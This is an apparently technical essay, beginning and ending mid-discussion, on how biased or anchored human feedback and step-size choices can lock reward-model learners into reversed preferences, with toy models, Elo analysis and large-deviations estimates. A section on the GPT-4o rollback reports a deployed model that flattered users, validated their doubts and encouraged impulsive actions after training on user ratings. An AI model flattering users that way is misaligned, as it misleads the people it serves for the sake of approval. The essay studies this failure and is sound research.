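| Current gap | Share of labels for A | Predicted share | Mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.14 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| −1.66 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | −0.06 |
| −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | +0.12 |
| 2.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Estimates below −0.21 converge to −1.66, and estimates above it converge to 2.15. At either value, the learner's predictions match the labels perfectly, so a developer who checked the reward model against fresh labels from the same interface would find nothing wrong.

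Neither stable equilibrium matches the true gap of 0.2. At 2.15, the learner ranks the answers correctly but overestimates the strength of the preference more than tenfold. At −1.66, it gets the ranking wrong as well as the strength, and with β = 0.25 the policy would write A, the answer most people prefer, about once in 770 responses. Even a learner that started exactly at 0.2 would drift away from it, because the mean field there is about +0.09.

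With one parameter, we can read stability off the table, but the slope of the mean field also gives a test that explains it. Near an equilibrium g*, the mean field is approximately m × (g − g*), where m is its slope at g*. A small deviation x = g − g* then follows dx/dt = m·x, whose solution is x(t) = x(0) × e^(mt). The deviation dies out if m is negative and grows if m is positive.

For feedback of this form, write u(g) for the log-odds of an A label, here 0.2 + 2 tanh(g). The slope of σ(u(g)) − σ(g) is σ′(u(g)) × u′(g) − σ′(g). At an equilibrium u(g*) = g*, so

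m = σ′(g*) × (u′(g*) − 1)

The factor σ′(g*) is always positive, so the equilibrium is stable if u′(g*) is less than 1 and unstable if it is more than 1. Stability therefore requires people's labels to respond less than one for one to a change in the system's estimate, measured in log-odds. At −0.21 the response is 1.92, so a small error produces labels that enlarge it. The response is only 0.27 at −1.66 and 0.11 at 2.15, because people's labels have already shifted nearly as far as they will go.

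The resulting forces are weak but persistent. At the wrong equilibrium, −1.66, the slope m is about −0.10, so with a step size of 0.1, a small displacement shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) about every 100 comparisons.

### Weak preferences are the ones at risk

Replace the numbers in the example with a true gap d, above zero, and an anchoring strength k. An equilibrium now satisfies g = d + k tanh(g). To find out when a negative one exists, set g = −x with x positive and rearrange:

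d = k tanh(x) − x

The right-hand side is 0 at x = 0. If k is 1 or less it then only falls, so no positive d can equal it and the wrong equilibrium doesn't exist. If k is above 1 it rises first, and peaks where its derivative is zero. The derivative of tanh(x) is 1/cosh²(x), so the peak is where cosh(x) = √k. At that point tanh(x) = √(1 − 1/k), and the height of the peak is

√(k(k − 1)) − arccosh(√k)

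The equation has two negative solutions if the true gap is smaller than this, and none if it is larger. The more negative solution is stable.

| Anchoring strength k | Wrong equilibrium exists if the true gap is below | Which means A's true share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | never | never |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 63% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 79% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 90% |

The 75% preference in the running example therefore cannot be reversed at k = 2, but it could be at k = 3. Even at k = 2, the estimate would settle at 3.09 instead of 1.10.

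A weak preference in this sense can still be important. The gap measures how consistently people choose A, and they may choose inconsistently because they barely care or because they find the answers hard to judge. For example, an answer with a subtle but serious error might win 45% of comparisons with a correct one.

The pattern doesn't depend on the hyperbolic tangent, which was chosen for convenience. Suppose the interface highlights whichever answer the system rates higher, and the highlight adds a fixed amount s to that answer's log-odds. The estimate can then settle at d + s or at d − s, and d − s has the wrong sign whenever s is larger than d. This is worse than the smooth version with the same maximum pull, because even the smallest difference in the system's ratings triggers the full effect. With a maximum pull of 2, a highlight can reverse any preference up to 88%, while the smooth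 version can reverse preferences up to 63%.

Hiding the system's view from labelers removes the problem, and hiding it only some of the time can be enough to remove the reversal. If a share b of the labels in the main example comes from people who can't see the system's view, the wrong equilibrium disappears once b passes about 0.235. At b = 0.25, the only remaining equilibrium is about 1.35, which is still inflated but has the right sign. A learner that starts in the basin of the old wrong equilibrium will leave slowly, since the mean field near −0.6 is only about +0.004. A developer who trains only on the blind labels gets the true gap of 0.2 but discards three-quarters of the data.

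### Chance decides between the basins

Suppose the learner starts at a gap of 0, which is in the basin of 2.15, and uses step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first person sees no lean and picks B with probability 45%. If they pick B, that single honest label moves the gap by 1 × (0 − 0.5), to −0.5, which is in the basin of the wrong equilibrium, −1.66.

The outcome can still change. From −0.5, the next label has a 33% probability of being A, which would raise the gap to −0.19, just back across the boundary. Across all possible label sequences, the probability that the learner is in the wrong basin is 45% after one comparison, 30% after two and 38% after three. As the steps shrink, crossings become rarer and eventually stop.

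A general result by Benaïm gives conditions under which the learner has a positive probability of staying on the wrong side for good. An estimate is attainable if the process has a positive probability of coming within any given distance of it after any given time. An attractor is a set that the mean field draws all nearby estimates into, and the simplest kind is a stable equilibrium. Benaïm's Theorem 7.3 shows that if an attractor's basin contains an attainable point, the process converges to that attractor with positive probability. Proposition 7.5 applies this to Robbins–Monro algorithms, under suitable conditions on the noise and the shrinking steps.

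The process has some chance of entering the basin late, when its steps are already small. Once it is well inside, the total remaining noise is small, so it has some chance of following the mean field to the attractor. The proof uses the product of these two chances, both above zero, as a lower bound on the probability of converging to the attractor.

Checking the condition for the anchored learner takes a little care, because one early B label doesn't make anything attainable in this sense. However, a label is B with probability at least 10% whatever the estimate. A long run of B labels is therefore always possible, and because the step sizes add up to infinity, a long enough run would carry the estimate from anywhere into the wrong basin, even after a million comparisons. The same argument works for A labels, which always have a probability of at least 14%. So the learner can end at −1.66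 and can end at 2.15. (It has no chance of settling at −0.21, where noise always dislodges it.)

The theorem doesn't give the size of these probabilities, which can be positive but negligible. After a million comparisons near 2.15, the chance of crossing to the wrong basin is far too small to matter. Most of the risk is at the start, when the steps are large and the estimate is near the boundary. With a constant step size, the estimate can also escape the wrong basin, though this may take a very long time.

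Refitting to all past labels doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to updating with shrinking steps. It has the same three equilibria and is even more sensitive to the first labels. After a single A label, the best-fitting gap is infinite and the next person picks A with probability 90%. After a single B label, that probability is 14%. A developer would normally penalize large scores to prevent this, which reduces the influence of the first few labels.

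### Do people lean towards what a system shows them?

In the model, a wrong equilibrium is stable only if people follow the system's view strongly enough. Experiments on AI-assisted labelling provide good evidence that people follow it, but only rough evidence that they follow it strongly enough.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 people tagged quotations from community conversations with themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it. When people worked without assistance, the tags that counted included 40% of those GPT-4 had chosen for the same quotations. When other groups could see GPT-4's tags, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling people that the suggestions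 came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

In log-odds, that is a shift of 1.9 to 2.3, close to the maximum pull of 2 in the main example. The comparison is rough because the annotators were tagging text instead of choosing between answers. A majority vote also exaggerates shifts in individual judgement, so each annotator probably moved by less. The experiment measured how far people moved toward GPT-4's suggestions, but the suggestions stayed fixed and the labels did not feed back into the system.

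The usual quality checks all improved as the labels moved towards GPT-4's opinion, including agreement between annotators, their confidence and GPT-4's measured accuracy. All five annotators agreed on 38% of GPT-4's tags when the interface pre-highlighted them, up from 8% without assistance. GPT-4's average F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

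Leaning towards a model is harmless or even helpful when the model is right, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that people also do it when the model is wrong. Raters judged whether statements were factually correct. On statements that the AI assistant had got wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than raters working alone.

There is less evidence about preferences specifically. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes one comparison in which three unassisted raters all chose A, each with only 50% confidence, while all the raters with AI assistance chose B, as the AI models had. This looks like the weak-preference case, but it is a single item picked to illustrate assistance going wrong. Raters also couldn't see the earlier conversation, so it isn't clear that B was a mistake. An earlier paper, *Do Recommender Systems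 Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports three laboratory experiments on how recommendations affect people's preferences, two of them about television programmes.

### Feedback that moves against the learner

People's feedback can also depend on the learner in the opposite direction. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Before training, the workers heard that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of each. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

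The dog was actually following a script. For the first two rounds it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. The first step of that round was the same action in all three groups, but the average feedback on it was +9.8 for dogs that had behaved badly, −18.3 for dogs that had behaved alright and −10.8 for dogs that had behaved well. People were judging the step against what they had come to expect from that dog.

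This refutes the assumption that feedback on an action is independent of the learner, but it doesn't support anchoring. If anything, the trainers pushed back against the dog's current level, which corresponds to a negative k in the toy model. With k = −2 and a true gap of 0.2, the equation's only solution is about 0.07, and it is stable. Such feedback makes preferences look weaker than they are but can't reverse them.

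A learner can do better still if it interprets the feedback correctly. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback approximates an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the learner's average behavior in the same situation. Suppose action A is worth 1, action B is worth 0, and the learner picks A 90% of the time. Its average is 0.9, so A receives feedback of +0.1 and B receives −0.9. As the learner picks A more often, the positive feedback for A shrinks toward zero.

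The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) changes the policy directly. Each update is the feedback times the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. Measuring feedback against the learner's average doesn't bias this update. The action probabilities add up to 1, so any change raises some and lowers others by the same total. Subtracting a constant from every action's feedback therefore has no effect on the average update. With advantage feedback, the updates follow the gradient of the expected reward, and the policy converges to a local optimum.

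TAMER, an earlier method, treats each piece of feedback as a sample of a fixed reward. MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where this fails. They trained a robot to stay still near a ball by giving it many rewards in quick succession, and later rewarded it once more for staying still. Because that single reward was smaller than the earlier total, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off even though the feedback was positive.

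COACH has a similar weakness with some types of feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three types: the immediate reward of an action, a yes or no on whether it was the action the trainer wanted, and the advantage. They argue that COACH should converge properly with advantage feedback, but that with the other two it converges to a policy that can be poor.

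The cause is a missing discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step it is delayed. In the paper's example, going left earns 4 and then 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as though γ were 1, so it learns to go left even when the trainer discounts later rewards enough to prefer going right. The trainer's feedback is accurate and consistent, but more of it doesn't help because the algorithm is optimizing the wrong objective.

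Shah and colleagues' corrected version, E-COACH (episodic COACH), multiplies the update at step t of each episode by γ^t. They prove that it converges with all three types of feedback, though, as with policy-gradient methods generally, it may converge to a local optimum or a saddle point. The proofs assume that the trainer follows one of the three formulas exactly, and the experiments used a small grid world. Real trainers may mix the types or switch between them, and nobody has shown what E-COACH does then.

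### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of biased feedback in a deployed language model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

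According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

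A modest change in the weights of the feedback signals could reverse the ranking of two answers, even if the users don't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores it 1 lower. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.2. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it loses by 0.1.

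The episode supports the claim that a constant bias in real feedback can change a model's behaviour on a large scale. ChatGPT's users also rate answers to their own prompts, the arrangement Shapira and colleagues expect to be most biased. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment isolating the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

We can't tell from this episode whether the flattering model was at a stable equilibrium, because OpenAI withdrew it within days, before anyone could see where further training on its users' feedback would lead. Small tests before the release suggest that this feedback would have sustained the flattery, since users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched it partly for that reason, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. User feedback after the release suggests the opposite, since it was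 among the signals that alerted OpenAI to the problem. People may enjoy flattery in a single answer but tire of it after a few days.

A direct test would train two copies of the model on the same kind of user ratings, one starting from the flattering version and the other from the version before it. If both became flattering, the ratings would have a fixed bias toward flattery strong enough to outweigh everything else in the reward. If each stayed roughly where it started, even after long training, the ratings would depend on which model users were used to, as in the anchored example. If both became frank, the flattery would have been a temporary error that more feedback could fix.

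## How do step size and noise decide where the learner ends up?

The anchored learner could end at either −1.66 or 2.15 with the same people giving the labels. Its step sizes affect which of the two it reaches first and how long it stays there. They also matter in the simpler case where the labels are honest and there is only one equilibrium.

### Steps that shrink too fast

Suppose again that people prefer A three times in four, so the true gap is 1.10. The learner's gap starts at 0, and its steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Each upward move is the step times the predicted probability of B, which is below one half once the gap is positive. The learner's gap therefore can't pass 0.46, even if everyone picks A.

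Where the learner stops is mostly luck. With honest labels, it stops at a gap of about 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and the first label alone accounts for half of the total step size. About 18% of these learners stop at a negative gap, which ranks B above A. The mean field still points towards a gap of 1.10, so this is not a spurious equilibrium, and restarting with larger steps would fix the problem.

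Halving the step size can work. If a learner starts with a step of 0.1 and halves it every 1,000 comparisons, its steps add up to 200, which is more than enough here.

### Steps of c/n

Steps of c/n have an infinite total, so the learner always reaches the equilibrium, but the constant c determines how fast. Renlund (2011), in *Limit theorems for stochastic approximation algorithms*, shows that the rate depends on p, the product of c and the absolute slope of the mean field at the equilibrium. If p is above 1/2, the error falls as 1/√n, the usual statistical rate. If it is below 1/2, the error falls more slowly, as 1/nᵖ. At a 75% preference, the absolute slope is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so c must be above 0.5/0.1875, or about 2.7, for the error to fall at the usual rate.

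| c | c × slope | Typical error after n comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | proportional to 1/n^0.19 |
| 2.67 | 0.50 | proportional to √(ln n / n) |
| 3 | 0.56 | 3.7/√n |
| 5.33 | 1 | 2.3/√n |
| 10 | 1.88 | 2.6/√n |

With c = 1, the learner improves so slowly that it can appear to have stopped. The remaining error falls by only 12% between the 10,000th and 20,000th comparisons, and about 7% of an error left by the first label remains after a million comparisons. Renlund could not identify the distribution of the error in this regime but expected it not to be normal.

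Choosing c too large is safer than choosing it too small. Compared with the best value, 5.33, c = 10 needs about 1.3 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, and c = 3 needs 2.5 times as many. But the developer doesn't know the slope in advance, because it depends on the gap the learner is estimating. If people choose A 90% of the time, c has to exceed 5.6, and if they choose A 99% of the time, it has to exceed 50.

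### Steps that shrink slowly

Step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√n, violate the second Robbins–Monro condition, that the squared steps have a finite sum, but for many problems this does no harm. *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation* (2024) proves convergence for steps of 1/n^ρ with any ρ between 0 and 1. If the noise scales with the estimate, ρ must still exceed 1/2 to get the best convergence rate.

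But slow schedules can also prevent convergence altogether. In Example 8.1 of Benaïm's 1999 survey, the estimate has two coordinates, a distance from a centre and an angle θ. The mean field pulls the distance towards 1 and turns the angle at the rate sin²θ, which is positive except at 0° and 180°, where it is zero. Every solution of the mean-field differential equation that starts away from the centre therefore converges to one of those two points on the circle of radius 1.

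The resting points at 0° and 180° are each stable from one side only. The mean field moves the estimate towards 180° from below and away from it above. A tiny push can therefore move an estimate from just below 180° to just above it, and the mean field then carries it round to 0°, where the same thing can happen again. With steps of 1/√n, the total variance of the remaining noise is always infinite, so the noise eventually pushes the estimate past each resting point and the algorithm circles for ever. The circling depends on this noise, because the differential equation itself has no limit cycle.

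With steps of 1/n, the circling stops. The estimate's distance from the resting point it is approaching shrinks roughly as 1/ln n, while the remaining noise shrinks as 1/√n and soon becomes too weak to carry the estimate that far. By the same comparison, steps of 1/n^k stop the circling once k passes 3/4. The estimate should therefore also circle with steps of 1/n^0.7, even though they satisfy both Robbins–Monro conditions.

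One-sided equilibria can occur in preference learning, but only by coincidence. In the anchored example with k = 2, one appears if the true gap is exactly 0.53, the threshold at which the wrong equilibrium vanishes. With only one parameter, once noise pushes the learner past this equilibrium, the learner moves to the correct ranking and stays there.

### Constant steps

With a constant step size, the estimate keeps fluctuating, and its long-run distribution gives the share of time it spends in each region. For the honest 75% preference and a small step size a, this distribution is centred near 1.10 with a standard deviation of about √(a/2). With a = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and a disturbance to the estimate loses most of its effect in about 53 comparisons. Halving the step size halves the variance but doubles the number of comparisons this takes.

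Elo ratings are the best-studied case. In *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, Cortez and Tossounian (2026) assume that players' true skills stay fixed and that Elo's formula for expected scores is right. They prove that the ratings approach a single long-run distribution exponentially fast from any fixed starting ratings. When K, the constant that scales each rating change, is small, the average error in that distribution is at most proportional to the square root of K.

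They also prove that the distribution has full support, meaning that the ratings have some chance of coming close to any set of values with the same total, however good the players' records are. For two players who only play each other, the usual chess step of about 0.37 gives the rating difference a standard deviation of roughly 75 points. If the stronger player wins 75% of the games, the weaker player has the higher rating well under 1% of the time.

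Constant steps also introduce a small bias. In the long run the average predicted probability must equal the true 75%, or the estimate would drift. Because the logistic curve flattens out above 0, a gap that fluctuates around 1.10 predicts slightly less than 75% on average, so its mean has to be higher, by about 0.0125 at step 0.1. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove more generally that the ratings are biased but each player's predicted chance of winning the next match is right on average. They also prove, for a version of Elo with capped ratings, that averaging the ratings over time gives a good estimate of the true ones. So a developer can keep a constant step and still remove most of the noise by averaging.

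*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) gives formulas for variance and response time, and checks them on 30 simulated players. The formulas predict the ratings reasonably well with K fixed at 60 and with K drawn at random from 10, 20 and 30.

The fluctuations matter in public leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes. Recent votes count for more, so shuffling the same votes can change the final ratings. *am-ELO* (2025) treats this as a flaw and proposes fitting all the votes at once by maximum likelihood, which removes the dependence on order. That makes sense for a fixed set of models and votes, but less so when preferences change, because a full refit gives the oldest votes as much weight as the newest.

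### Where a noisy learner spends its time

With several stable equilibria, a constant step allows the learner to visit all of them. Their relative shares of its time come from large-deviations theory, the mathematics of how unlikely rare events are. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, apply it to gradient descent with a constant step size and noisy gradients. They prove that, for small steps, the time spent near each equilibrium is roughly proportional to

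e^(−energy / step size)

The energy measures how hard it is for noise to move the learner to that equilibrium from the others. By chance, a run of labels can push the estimate against the mean field, which is less likely when the mean field is strong or the noise is weak. The difficulty of a move between two equilibria is the difficulty of pushing against the mean field, added up along the easiest route. The energy is the smallest total difficulty of a set of moves that connects every other equilibrium to this one.

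If the noise is normally distributed with the same variance σ² everywhere, the energy is twice the loss divided by σ². For example, if two minima have losses of 0.10 and 0.15 and σ² is 1, a learner with step size 0.1 spends about 37% as much time near the worse minimum as near the better one. At step size 0.01, the ratio is about 1 to 22,000. A smaller step concentrates more of the learner's time near the better minimum.

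The favoured minimum isn't always the one with the lowest loss. Earlier experiments on neural networks found that the noise shrinks in proportion to the loss, and Azizian and colleagues show that when it does, the flatness of a minimum matters more than its depth. The noise in preference labels also varies. A label's variance is 0.25 when people split evenly but 0.09 when they split 90 to 10, so an equilibrium where people nearly all agree is harder to leave, even if they agree on the wrong answer.

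These long-run shares describe learners with a constant step size. Azizian and colleagues knew of no results that quantify the outcome when the step size shrinks to zero over time.

### How long a wrong equilibrium lasts

A long-run share matters little if the learner needs a trillion labels to reach it. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) estimate how long stochastic gradient descent takes to find the global minimum in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*. The average number of steps is roughly e^(E/step size), where E depends on the trap that is hardest to escape among those the learner might fall into, including traps off the direct route.

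The paper's main example is a two-dimensional function with three minima in a row. The learner starts at the middle one, and the global minimum is on one side. Sometimes the learner first falls into the minimum on the other side, which is deeper than the middle one. Escaping from it takes so long that these runs dominate the average time to reach the global minimum. In 500 simulated runs at each step size, that average grew exponentially with the inverse of the step size, at close to the predicted rate.

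*Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) derives the same exponential law for economic models in which agents learn with a constant step size. In one of its models, the most likely escape path is the usual convergence path in reverse.

In the anchored example we can calculate the barriers directly, which is necessary because the example doesn't meet the conditions of the theorems by Azizian and colleagues. (They need a stronger pull, relative to the noise, when the estimate is far away.) The usual shortcut is the diffusion approximation, which replaces the separate jumps with a smooth random motion that has the same average and variance. The barrier is then the sum, over small intervals from the equilibrium to the boundary at −0.21, of

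2 × |mean field| / (variance of a label) × length of the interval

This gives a barrier of 0.67 for leaving −1.66 and 2.56 for leaving 2.15.

The approximation keeps only the mean and variance of each jump, but rare events also depend on the rest of the distribution. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (2016) shows that the approximation generally gives the wrong exponent in models of population extinction. *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (2015) agrees in principle, but found the two methods indistinguishable in the cases that could be simulated. For the anchored learner, using the actual two-valued labels gives barriers of 0.62 and 2.08. The difference from the approximation looks small for the wrong equilibrium, but it grows when the barrier is divided by the step size and then exponentiated.

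At step 0.1, e^(0.62/0.1) is about 490, and at step 0.05, e^(0.62/0.05) is about 240,000. To get waiting times, we also have to account for how slowly the estimate moves around its equilibrium, which multiplies the first figure by about 530 labels and the second by about 1,050. Leaving the wrong equilibrium therefore takes about 260,000 labels on average at step 0.1 and 250 million at step 0.05.

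The table also shows the chance that a learner starting at 0, which is just inside the right basin, reaches the wrong equilibrium before the right one. All figures are approximate.

| Constant step size | Chance of going to −1.66 first | Labels to leave −1.66 | Labels to leave 2.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 6,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1 | 17% | 260,000 | 650 billion |
| 0.05 | 10% | 250 million | 10²¹ |
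| 0.01 | 0.2% | 10³⁰ | more than 10⁹⁰ |

Averaging labels has the same effect on the barrier as shrinking the step. If each update uses the average of 64 labels, the noise variance falls by a factor of 64 and the exponent rises by the same factor. Asghari and colleagues use batches of this size, which would make it practically impossible for the anchored learner at step 0.1 to escape by chance. Someone would have to change the feedback or restart the learner.

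### Choosing a schedule

Small early steps help only if the starting estimate is already in the right basin, because they make the learner less likely to stray into the wrong one. Small steps later make the wrong basin harder to leave. At a step size of 0.01, a learner that starts at 0 almost always goes to 2.15, while one that starts at −0.5, perhaps because of a biased first dataset, almost always goes to −1.66 and stays there.

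Large steps can move a learner away from a bad starting point if they last long enough. After 30,000 labels at step size 0.2, a learner that began at −1.66 has less than a 1% chance of still being there. It is also unlikely to have reached 2.15 and come back, since leaving 2.15 takes about 10 million labels. The developer can then shrink the steps to reduce the noise.

A schedule that starts with large steps and shrinks them immediately, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, has the disadvantages of both large and small steps. *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation* (2010) bounds the lock-in probability, which is the chance that a learner converges to a given attractor once it has entered the attractor's basin. *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps* (2017) proves, for a broader class of algorithms, that this chance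 approaches 1 the later the learner is seen near the attractor. With steps of 1/n, if an anchored learner is near −1.66 after n comparisons, the chance that it ever leaves is at most about e^(−0.62n), which is far below one in a billion after 50 comparisons.

Shrinking the steps much more slowly avoids this. With steps of c/ln n, the chance of leaving the wrong equilibrium (−1.66) at the n-th comparison falls roughly as 1/n^(0.62/c), and the chance of leaving the right one (2.15) as 1/n^(2.08/c). If c is between 0.62 and 2.08, the chances of leaving the wrong equilibrium have an infinite sum, while the chances of leaving the right one have a finite sum. The learner therefore keeps escaping from the wrong equilibrium but eventually stops leaving the right one. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method that starts with a lot of randomness and gradually removes it, works on the same principle.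 But with c = 1, a learner that starts at −1.66 typically needs a few million labels to escape.

Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* that decaying the step size can greatly speed up the search for a global minimum in problems with many parameters. Their result covers functions that split, perhaps after a rotation, into a sum of pieces with only a few variables each. On these functions, a constant step size small enough to stay near the global minimum needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the number of variables to get there, while a suitable decaying schedule needs only polynomially many and succeeds with probability at least 2/3. The schedule spends some time at each step size so that each phase gives the next a good starting point, and it doesn't need to know how the function splits.

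Reward models may not split up this way, and the proof assumes normally distributed noise, some technical conditions, and a fixed loss whose global minimum is the goal. In the anchored example, annealing favours the equilibrium at 2.15. The true gap of 0.2 isn't an equilibrium, so no schedule can make the learner settle there unless the steps shrink so fast that it stops there by accident.

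## Can a non-convex reward model go wrong even with unbiased feedback?

A neural network reward model can settle on a reversed preference even if every label is unbiased and the network could represent the true reward exactly. The difference in reward between two options is a nonlinear function of the network's parameters, so the loss can have several local minima. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss has a single minimum, so unbiased labels and varied comparisons lead the learner to the true reward.

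### A trap with one parameter

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and computes the gap between A and B as

g(w) = w³ − 3w − 3

If the true gap is 1, people choose A 73% of the time. The model reproduces this rate only at w ≈ 2.20.

The update again follows the gradient of the log-probability of the observed choice, but the learner now adjusts w instead of the gap itself. By the chain rule, this multiplies the update by the slope of g, which is 3w² − 3. Averaged over honest labels, the mean field is

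[σ(1) − σ(g(w))] × (3w² − 3)

The bracketed term is the prediction error, which is zero only at w = 2.20. The slope of g is zero at w = −1 and w = 1. A small change in w doesn't change the prediction there, so the learner stops no matter how wrong the prediction is.

| w | Gap | Predicted probability of A | Mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −5 | 0.01 | +6.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.05 | −2.1 |
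| 1 | −5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −4.1 | 0.02 | +2.7 |
| 2.20 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 5.1 | 0.99 | −4.1 |

To check stability, differentiate the mean field. At w = −1 and w = 1 its slope is the prediction error times 6w, which gives −2.8 and +4.3. At 2.20 it is −σ′(1) times the squared slope of g, or about −26. So −1 and 2.20 are stable and 1 is unstable. With small steps, learners that start below 1 go to −1, and those that start above 1 go to 2.20. (The steps do have to be small. Above about 0.08, the average update near 2.20 overshoots by more than the error it corrects.)

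A learner that starts at w = 0 begins with a gap of −3. Most labels favour A, so training raises the gap, and the fastest way to do that from w = 0 is to lower w. With a step size of 0.01, w reaches about −0.9 after some 90 comparisons, and the gap levels off near −1. To reach the true gap of 1, w would have to rise past 1, where the gap is −5 and the learner's predictions are much worse. With β = 0.25, the policy writes A 2% of the time, compared with 98% under the true gap.

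The model's final average loss is 1.04, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%, and the best possible loss is 0.58. Training still looks like progress because the loss started at 2.24. Fresh labels expose the error, since the model predicts that 27% of people will choose A and 73% do. They would not expose the anchored learner's error, because its predictions matched its labels perfectly at the wrong equilibrium. In a real reward model the best possible loss is unknown, so a developer could mistake a milder trap for ordinary disagreement among raters.

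Noise doesn't help this learner escape either. At w = −1 the update is zero whichever answer the person picks. If every step is below 1/6, a learner that starts between −1 and 1 stays there whatever labels it receives, and if the step is also constant, it converges to −1 with probability 1. This result depends on having only one pair of answers. With varied comparisons, the gaps would be flat at different values of w, so the updates would still be noisy at the local minimum. The learner could then eventually escape, though the time this takes grows exponentially as the steps shrink.

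### Unstable points and saddles

The equilibrium at w = 1 is much less of a worry. In 1990 Robin Pemantle proved that algorithms with steps of 1/n have zero probability of converging to this kind of equilibrium, where the mean field points away on both sides. The result requires that the noise near the equilibrium push both up and down, by average amounts that stay above some fixed positive number.

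This happens because, after n comparisons, the noise has a fixed chance of moving the estimate about 1/√n from the equilibrium. All the later noise adds up to roughly the same distance, so there is also a fixed chance that the mean field carries the estimate away before noise can bring it back. These chances keep recurring, so the estimate eventually leaves for good. Section 9 of Benaïm's 1999 survey extends the result to many parameters, provided the noise pushes in every direction.

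Reward models can easily violate the noise condition, because a label moves the parameters only in directions that change the gap. The cubic model violates it at w = 1, where the noise vanishes, but the learner still leaves that point unless it starts or lands exactly there. Close to w = 1, a label for A multiplies the learner's distance from that point by about 1 + 6 × step size, while a label for B shrinks the distance by far less.

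With two parameters, the loss can also have saddles, where it curves up in one direction and down in another. Let the learned gap be u × v and the true gap again be 1. The mean field is zero at u = v = 0, because changing either parameter alone has no effect on the product. Small deviations from this point grow along the line u = v and shrink along u = −v. A learner that starts at (0.1, −0.099), almost on the second line, takes more than 300 comparisons to move away from the saddle with a step size of 0.1. Saddles therefore cause delays that can look like convergence, but they rarely trap a learner that starts at a random point.

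### Many rewards that fit equally well

The model u × v also has a flat direction, along which the parameters change but the loss doesn't. Every point on the curve uv = 1 predicts the labels perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1).

This is harmful only if points on the curve disagree about some other comparison. Suppose the same model also scores a third answer, C, and C's score minus B's is just u. Given the same labels, a learner that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends near (1, 1) and prefers C to B, while one that starts at (−0.1, −0.1) ends near (−1, −1) and prefers B to C. As in the earlier example of accuracy and length, we can't tell from the labels which learner is right.

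The labels do slightly affect where along the curve the learner ends up. An update with step size a multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − a² × (label − prediction)², whatever the label is. With a constant step size, noise therefore slowly moves the two parameters towards equal size. At a step size of 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by a factor of e about every 500 comparisons. This drift doesn't depend on people's opinion of C or favour the correct sign of u.

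### Do large models have bad local minima?

A common reply is that traps like the one at w = −1 disappear in large networks. A local minimum has to curve upwards in every direction, and with billions of directions at least one usually leads down. Adding a single parameter to the cubic model shows how this can work:

g(w, v) = w³ − 3w − 3 + v

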